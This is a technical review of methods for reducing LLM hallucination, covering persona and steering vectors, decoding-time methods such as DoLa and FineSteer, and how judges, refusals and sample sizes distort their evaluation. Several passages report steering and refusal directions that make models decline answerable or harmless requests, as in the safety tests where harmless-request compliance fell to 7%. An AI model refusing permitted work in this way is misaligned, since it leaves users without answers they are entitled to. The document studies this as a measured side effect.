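In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as malice, flattery and hallucination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make one. The model answers the same questions under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that suppress it. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the prompt's instructions. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the remaining answers from each set of prompts.

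For the hallucination vector, one prompt instructs the model to "make up a plausible answer rather than admitting uncertainty", and the other instructs it to acknowledge its limits. The vector therefore captures a tendency to invent answers rather than the difference between true and false statements. Subtracting it may make a model answer "I don't know" more often without correcting any false information it has learned.

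Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, tested this vector and five others on instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. When the researchers strengthened a trait, coherence collapsed quickly. When they suppressed one, coherence declined later and less steeply. Their published examples for a humorous persona show the pattern:

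| Strength | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At a strength of 2, the reply consisted largely of the word "like". Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that ruined the text. A model can still choose the right option when it can no longer write a paragraph, so MMLU is a poor way to detect damaged language.

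Because the residual stream combines the output of every earlier layer, Izawa and colleagues suspected that changing it also amplifies unrelated information. For each trait, they found the three attention heads in a single layer that contributed most, and steered only those. The next table shows how well each version suppressed hallucination while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Higher scores are better.

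| Where the vector acts | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the end of a layer | 33.6 | 13.7 |
| Residual stream after the attention step | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| Output of all attention heads in the layer | 37.1 | 47.2 |
| Three attention heads | **62.6** | **89.2** |

Steering three heads worked best on both models, but the prompts in this test had told the models to hallucinate. The results show that steering can counteract such an instruction, but not that it reduces the mistakes a model makes without one. The coherence prompt, like Sun and Zhang's, reserves the top score for answers without hallucinations, so the two scores are not independent. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

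### Effects that vary and sometimes reverse

A steering vector that works on average can still push many answers the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes, using Llama 2 7B Chat. For each question, they measured how far the vector moved the logit of the desired answer relative to that of the other answer. The average shift was towards the desired answer, but on about a third of the questions the shift was away from it. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

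Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the training examples agreed more closely on a direction. Suppose two pairs of answers give the activation differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average, (4, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to each. If the differences are instead (1, 4) and (1, −4), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.24, so the resulting vector barely resembles either example. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the vector.

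Braun (2025) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer version of the work, that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. More examples would not solve this problem, because repeated samples of 200 or more examples already produced nearly identical vectors, even for behaviours where steering worked poorly.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (a correlation of −0.05). However, they measured separation as the raw distance between the two groups, while Braun and colleagues took the spread within each group into account. A large distance helps little if the examples are widely scattered. Bas and Novak also judged written answers at many steering strengths, whereas Braun and colleagues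 mostly used one strength and compared only two answer tokens.

How well a steering vector works can also depend on which activations it is made from. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats for making a vector and found that none was clearly best. But *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a study of three instruction-tuned models, reports large differences between sources. The best vectors came from activations at the point where a model was about to begin or continue the desired behaviour, rather than simply from text that already displayed it.

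### Choosing a vector for each question

If hallucinations have different causes, one steering vector is unlikely to correct them all. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore determines for each question whether to steer the model and which vector to use.

The first step compares the question with examples known to need steering. The activations of those examples vary mostly along a few directions. After subtracting the examples' average activation from that of the new question, the method computes

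score = squared length along those directions / total squared length

If the remainder is (3, 4) and the examples vary only along the first axis, the score is 9/25, or 0.36. A high score turns steering on. The second step groups the differences between good and bad answers into clusters, each with its own vector. A small trained network mixes these vectors to suit the question and adds a finer correction. FineSteer took about 0.1% longer per token than a method with a fixed vector, so it uses far less compute than sampling several answers.

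Weng and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA with GPT-4 as the judge. TruthFlow is an earlier method that also computes a new vector for each question.

| Answers judged true | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| Inference-time intervention | 50.4% | 47.9% |
| TruthFlow | 54.8% | 49.9% |
| FineSteer | **62.4%** | **54.3%** |

Inference-time intervention gained much less here than on Alpaca, and it gained nothing on Qwen. FineSteer did best on both models. Judging from the percentages, the test set had about 409 questions, so FineSteer's gain on Qwen is about 24 answers. The researchers did not report how many answers were informative, so some of the gain could come from refusals.

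*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) presents another method, which weakens the steering vector when the model already tends toward the desired behaviour and switches it off for unfamiliar prompts. Selective steering may also preserve coherence in larger models. In tests of honesty and compassion on Qwen3.6-27B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that output became less coherent as uniform steering grew stronger, while two selective variants changed the activations in a more controlled way.

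### More true answers, more refusals or broken text

A fall in false answers can mean three different things. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and three methods each halve its false answers:

| | Correct | False | Declined | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Method A | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Method B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Method C | 45 | 20 | 10 | 25 |

Only method A makes the model more accurate. Method B makes it decline questions it could have answered, and method C damages its language. A and B would both score 80% on a truthfulness measure that counts refusals as true.

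*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) extracted one direction from refusals due to missing knowledge and another from refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction to a model's activations generally made it refuse more prompts that it would otherwise have answered, with the largest effect in a Llama model and the smallest in a Gemma model.

A steering vector can suppress true statements along with false ones. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) studied steering against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, and found that it also reduced agreement with factual statements by 20%. The vector may overlap with the direction for refusal, so the model may not have lost any knowledge. A test that presented only false beliefs would have missed this side effect.

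The broken text that strong steering can produce is easy to misclassify. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) counted refusals with a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot". The program matched reference labels on 78% of responses overall, but on only 50% at the strongest steering, where the model often repeated itself endlessly. This repetitive text contained no refusal phrases, so the program counted it as an answer.

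Safety tests by Weng and colleagues show that steering can block attacks but badly damage a model's other abilities. With vectors designed to block harmful requests, TruthFlow raised the share of attacks that Qwen2.5-7B blocked from 21% to 98%. But the model's compliance with harmless requests fell from 96% to 7%, and its accuracy on primary-school maths problems fell from 97% to zero. FineSteer blocked 99% of attacks and kept both other scores within two percentage points of the original. Weng and colleagues didn't repeat these checks with the truthfulness vectors, which may have different side effects.

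### Steering and topic drift

There is little evidence on whether steering can keep a text on its subject. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* used a vector made from the word "weddings" to bring that topic into continuations of "I went up to my friend and said". The prompt did not mention weddings, so steering introduced a new topic, which is nearly the opposite of preventing drift. A similar vector for honeybees might keep a reply about honey on its subject. However, a developer would need a new vector for each topic, and the model could still write about bees without answering the question.

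Steering toward a trait can itself cause drift. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate how relevant each answer was to the question. Steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models prompted to show the same traits. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steered model often abandoned the question and just displayed the trait. These averages cover all trials, which may include strengths too high for practical use. The relevance score also penalised hallucinations, so it does not measure drift alone. This is a particular problem because hallucination was one of the 50 traits, and steering raised its score by more than 60 points over prompting.

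In a conversation, steering also has to keep its effect steady over several turns. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that the version of its method that removes unrelated variation maintained both the chosen concept and fluency about as well as a written instruction did, while other steering methods drifted. The test measured whether the model kept expressing the concept, which would count as staying on topic only if the concept were what the user had asked about.

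## What controlled comparisons of the methods show

Researchers who propose a decoding method usually test it themselves, choosing the model, baseline and judge. When researchers test many methods under the same conditions, simple baselines tend to do well.

### Fifteen methods on instruction-tuned models

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) compared 15 methods on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, another hallucination test. Sun did not run every model on every test, and the most complete results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. DoLa and inference-time intervention made their best-known gains on early models that scored around 30%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already scores 61.1% with greedy decoding, so it has less room to improve.

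Sun used six controls, though not all of them in every experiment. Sun trained the learned methods on questions that were not in the test, used several judge models to grade the answers, and compared the methods with simple baselines such as a lower temperature. Sun also examined the effects of length and refusals, calculated confidence intervals, and repeated some runs.

The table shows the share of answers that Llama 3.3 70B judged both true and informative. Differences come from unrounded scores.

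| Method | Questions | Greedy | With method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1% | 62.1% | +1.0 |
| TRACE-LD (learned adapter) | 817 | 61.1% | 59.1% | −2.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0% | 57.0% | −2.0 |
| Inference-time intervention, best of four settings | 100 | 58.0% | 56.0% | −2.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 |
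| Reasoning before answering | 200 | 61.0% | 73.0% | +12.0 |

DoLa, contrastive decoding and inference-time intervention each scored two answers below greedy decoding, which could easily be chance. If n is the number of questions and d is the share on which exactly one of two methods succeeds, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √(d / n)

TRACE-LD succeeded on 72 questions where greedy decoding failed and failed on 88 where greedy decoding succeeded. The two methods therefore differed on 160 of 817 questions, so d was 19.6%. That gives a margin of error of 3.0 points with 817 questions, 6.1 with 200 and 8.7 with 100. If the other methods differed from greedy decoding about as often, these results make gains of 12 points or more very unlikely but are compatible with gains of about 5.

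Contrastive decoding mostly made the model more cautious. At a strength of 0.5, 93% of answers were true, compared with 66% for greedy decoding, but fewer were informative and the combined score was slightly lower. As Sun raised the strength from 0.1 to 2, informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while true answers stayed between 84% and 93% without a trend. The combined score fell from 66% to 40%. The combined score at a strength of 0.1 looks better than greedy decoding's, but it comes from only 50 questions.

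TRACE-LD, a small trained network that adjusts the logits, lowered the score on HaluEval QA by 5.8 points, more than chance would explain. It changed 15.3% of the model's token choices, and about half of the changes involved function words such as "the", so it seems to have disturbed the text in general instead of correcting facts. An earlier version raised the score by 7.5 points after training on data that overlapped with 27.2% of the test questions. The overlap may not explain the gain, because the two versions also used different generation settings, and a simpler adapter did no better with overlapping data.

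### Reasoning and self-critique prompts

The largest gains came from changing the prompt, which is not decoding-time control. Asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason before answering raised its score by 12 points on 200 questions. A version of the prompt that limited the model to short answers raised it by 14 points. Those answers averaged 245 characters, compared with 554 for greedy decoding, so extra length can't explain the gain. Reasoning also raised the model's TriviaQA score from 75.6% to 81.2%.

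The benefit depends on the model and the prompt. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's TriviaQA score from 62.8% to 78.8%, but its TruthfulQA score was 75.5% with reasoning and 76.1% without it. Sun's records don't include the number of questions for these Qwen results. Prompting Llama to act as a fact-checker raised its score by 19.1 points on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, but the prompt also included an instruction to consider common beliefs, which are what TruthfulQA tests.

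In self-critique, the model answers, criticises its answer and then revises it. The criticism may be unnecessary, because rewriting without it scored 73.5% on the 200 questions, the same as critique followed by revision. A different self-critique prompt, the one in the table above, scored only 65.5% on the same questions.

### One set of answers, opposite verdicts

Sun then gave the stored self-critique answers to two more judge models, Qwen-235B and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last two columns separate the 382 revisions that were shorter than the first answer from the 408 that were longer.

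| Judge | First answers | Revised answers | Difference | Shorter revisions | Longer revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 | −1.0 | +7.1 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | 53.6% | +2.7 | +1.6 | +4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 35.5% | −3.9 | 0.0 | −7.4 |

The judges disagreed mainly about the longer revisions. First answers were limited to 128 tokens and revisions to 256, so 595 first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 revisions. The revisions may have scored better under the Llama judge partly because fewer of them were cut off.

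A strict judge could penalise the same extra length, because a longer answer usually makes more claims, and one false claim makes the whole answer untruthful. The extra claims may also be less reliable, as Zhao and colleagues found with biographies. Sun had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which judge was right.

The 12-point gain from reasoning comes from the Llama judge's grades alone, because Sun could not recover the texts of those answers. The same judge can give different results. When the Llama judge graded the TRACE-LD and greedy answers again, a 2-point loss became a 1-point gain. In another test, scores for the same 100 greedy answers ranged from 76% to 83% across three versions of the grading prompt.

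### What defenders of decoding methods can answer

Sun reimplemented both DoLa, whose official code does not support Llama 3, and inference-time intervention. A poor result in Sun's study could therefore reflect the new code or the settings rather than the method. Weng and colleagues found that inference-time intervention raised the same model's share of true answers by about 5 points, though they didn't report how informative the answers were.

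The case against DoLa doesn't depend on Sun's version, because Da Silva and colleagues had already found that DoLa gave little or no gain on multiple-choice tests for most newer models, even after they searched over settings.

Newer methods may also do better than the ones Sun tested. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a line to each token's logits across the layers, uses it to adjust the final prediction, and reports an improvement of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA. *PruneCD* (2025) contrasts a model with a pruned version of itself and reports gains on Llama models and Mistral-7B-Instruct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) reports that its method gets higher multiple-choice scores on Llama 3 8B than ordinary decoding and nearly all the rival methods it tested. In all three papers, the inventors tested their own method.

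### Comparisons on long answers

Sun's questions were short, so the results are little guide to how the methods perform on biographies or reports. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared decoding methods on three instruction-tuned models, and its tests included biographies. Like DoLa, the later methods SLED, END and ActLCD use differences between layers. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own text. DESCAPE is the researchers' own method. The table shows each method's FActScore as a percentage.

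| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| Beam search | 44.9 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| DoLa | 47.3 | 45.6 | 28.6 |
| SLED | 49.3 | 45.0 | 39.1 |
| END | 37.2 | 21.6 | 38.3 |
| ActLCD | 43.2 | 46.7 | 40.9 |
| Self-Refine | 50.7 | 47.8 | 44.0 |
| DESCAPE | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

None of the four earlier layer-based methods beat greedy decoding by more than 2.2 points on any model, and some did much worse. DESCAPE estimates how strongly each candidate token depends on a group of middle layers. It rewards tokens with moderate dependence and penalises those with unusually high dependence, which Ryu and colleagues found more often in hallucinated text.

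DESCAPE gained 20 points on Llama but less than one on the other two models. The signal from the middle layers may account for little of the Llama gain. In a pilot test on 100 samples, the full method scored 61.6, and the same search without the penalty and reward scored 57.8.

FActScore can also rise because a model declines more requests. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that DoLa raised the score of Llama 2 13B Chat from 52.5 to 59.8, but the share of requests the model answered fell from 77.0% to 55.8%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, DoLa lowered the score from 63.8 to 61.3.

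Integrative decoding, which combines several drafts, also has uneven results. It worked well on a Llama 3 model but brought limited improvements on two others, according to *Monitoring Decoding* (2025).

The decoding method can greatly affect how well a summary matches the facts in its source. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) scored how well news articles supported a LLaMA model's summaries. Beam search scored 86.1, greedy decoding 83.6 and random sampling about 67. A new method shown only to beat random sampling may therefore be no better than greedy decoding.

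### Invented software packages

When a model recommends a software package, a program can check whether the package exists, so no judge model is needed. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, used this check to compare methods on eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recommended packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages, and each method's settings stayed the same throughout.

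The next table gives the share of recommended packages that did not exist, averaged over models and languages. The last column averages the published rates without the two DeepSeek models, on which several methods failed badly. In nudging, a second model replaces tokens when the first is unsure.

| Method | All eight models | Without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| Greedy | 25.6% | 21.7% |
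| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| ActLCD | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 17.1% |
| Self-Refine | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Retrieval from the package registry | 18.1% | 17.3% |

Even without DeepSeek, none of the three contrastive methods beat greedy decoding. DoLa and ActLCD ran with a repetition penalty that greedy decoding did not have, so the comparison is not entirely fair. For two models, the published rates for sampling and greedy decoding are identical in all four languages. Random sampling would hardly ever produce such a match, so one set may be a copy of the other.

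Nudging did well outside the DeepSeek family, but it recommended far fewer packages, about 17,600 for the Python tasks compared with 47,800 for greedy decoding. The second model may also have contributed knowledge, since the settings specify the largest model in each family. To check whether the recommendations were useful, Djire and colleagues compared them with packages whose descriptions matched the task. Greedy decoding scored highest on this measure. None of the other comparisons comes as close to testing whether output stays on topic.

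Retrieval had the lowest average rate of invented packages, even though it raised the rate for seven of the eight models in JavaScript. When prompts asked for a package that didn't exist, retrieval or Self-Refine gave the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. DoLa did worse than greedy decoding in 24 of those combinations. A method that only adjusts token probabilities can't look up whether a package exists, and a false name in the prompt makes that name more likely.

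### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models reason at length before they answer, but longer reasoning does not reliably reduce hallucination. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered hallucination in some models, including Grok-3 mini, and raised it in others. *PhantomBench* reports that reasoning models hallucinate more about nonexistent concepts than other models do, though a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate.

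In *HalluWorld* (2026), the effect of extended reasoning on hallucination depended on the type of question. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the answer from the supplied context, turning on extended reasoning cut its hallucination rate from 3.7% to 1.7%. When it had to work out what would happen next, the rate rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

Reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports this in Qwen3 models on TriviaQA and attributes it to instability during reasoning, since the models often had the correct fact. These findings limit how far Sun's results apply to newer models, because Sun added reasoning to models that otherwise answered directly.

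Decoding-time control can change how long a model reasons. *DoubtLess* (2026) added the difference between a small model's "brief" and "verbose" predictions to the logits of a 32-billion-parameter model, which shortened the larger model's reasoning by 31%. Adjustments of the same size to randomly chosen tokens changed the length by only 1%, so the direction of the adjustment caused the effect. In Bendre and colleagues' image tests, by contrast, random noise worked at least as well as the contrastive methods. A small model's predictions can be used to make a larger model briefer, but they may contain no better information about which facts are true.

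### Effects on faithfulness and creativity

A method that strengthens a model's own knowledge can make it ignore a document it has been given. Bi and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat false statements, such as that the official language of the United States is German, and asked questions whose answers depended on them. They counted an answer as correct if it followed the supplied statements.

With ten examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.3%. DoLa lowered this to 66.5%, inference-time intervention to 67.5%, and TruthX, another method that edits activations, to 32.7%. Contrastive decoding lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 86.1% to 67.1%.

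Some of the loss could come from damage to the models' reasoning, since the questions required several steps. But Bi and colleagues also found that the methods raised the scores of tokens from the models' own knowledge and lowered those of tokens from the supplied facts. Context-aware decoding does the reverse, so before choosing a method, a developer needs to decide whether the model should favor the document or its own knowledge when the two conflict.

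The effects on creative work were smaller. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on programming problems and stories. DoLa reduced the variety of phrases in stories by 2–8%. It also usually reduced the use of unusual programming techniques, by up to about 2.5%. Retrieval, which they tested only on programming, had no consistent effect. Chain-of-verification, a prompting method in which a model writes and answers questions to check its own draft, increased variety in most models.

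GPT-5-mini judged the stories' coherence and the share of instructions they followed. The combined score barely changed with any method. This suggests that DoLa did little damage to coherence, although better instruction-following could have offset a drop in coherence.

### Running cost

The time a method adds per token depends mainly on how many times it runs the model. DoLa needs one run per token and context-aware decoding needs two. *CoCoLex* (2025) measured the time context-aware decoding adds on legal texts, and *PromptCD* (2026) did the same for its own method, which contrasts two prompts.

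| Method | Time per token, relative to ordinary decoding | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| SLED and ActLCD | 1.08 | Ryu and colleagues |
| DESCAPE | 1.10 | Ryu and colleagues |
| DoLa | 1.11 | Ryu and colleagues |
| Beam search | 1.54 | Ryu and colleagues |
| Contrast between two prompts | 1.6–1.8 | *PromptCD* |
| Context-aware decoding | 1.71–1.75 | *CoCoLex* |
| END | 1.83 | Ryu and colleagues |
| Self-Refine | 7.24 | Ryu and colleagues |

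The total computation also depends on the length of the output. Sun estimates that prompted reasoning takes about 1.5 times as much computation as greedy decoding, but that the short version takes only half as much because it generates fewer tokens. *DoubtLess* took 119 seconds per problem on average, compared with 156 for plain decoding, even though each step required extra computation.

A decoding method can improve faithfulness without slowing the model down. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them, which saves time. *SFAD* (2026) adapts this technique to favour text that the supplied document supports. On 200 examples, it ran 2.48 times as fast as ordinary decoding and scored 85.2 for faithfulness, while standard speculative decoding scored 38.5. Context-aware decoding and two variants ran at 0.52 to 0.82 times the speed of ordinary decoding.

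### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair test changes only the decoding method and keeps the model, questions, prompt, token limit and any repetition penalty the same. Each method gets the same amount of tuning, on questions not used in the test. The baselines include greedy decoding and a few lower temperatures.

Tests of contrastive methods need two more controls: the plausibility threshold without the subtraction, and random adjustments of the same size. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) showed why in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, where they traced image models' apparent gains on a yes-or-no test to the threshold and to a general shift toward one answer. Neither corrects particular hallucinations. Bendre and colleagues later confirmed this with their own controls.

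The test also needs enough questions. If two methods disagree as often as TRACE-LD and greedy decoding did, estimating the difference between them with a margin of error of 2 points requires about 1,900 questions, more than twice as many as TruthfulQA has.

The same judge must grade the baseline and the new method, and a second judge from a different model family should grade the same stored answers. People need to check a sample of the grades, especially where the judges disagree. Researchers should report truth, informativeness and refusals separately, along with the number of supported and unsupported claims in long texts.

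None of these comparisons measured topic drift directly. Doing so would require long answers of similar length and a judge that is given the original prompt and rates each statement's relevance separately from its truth.
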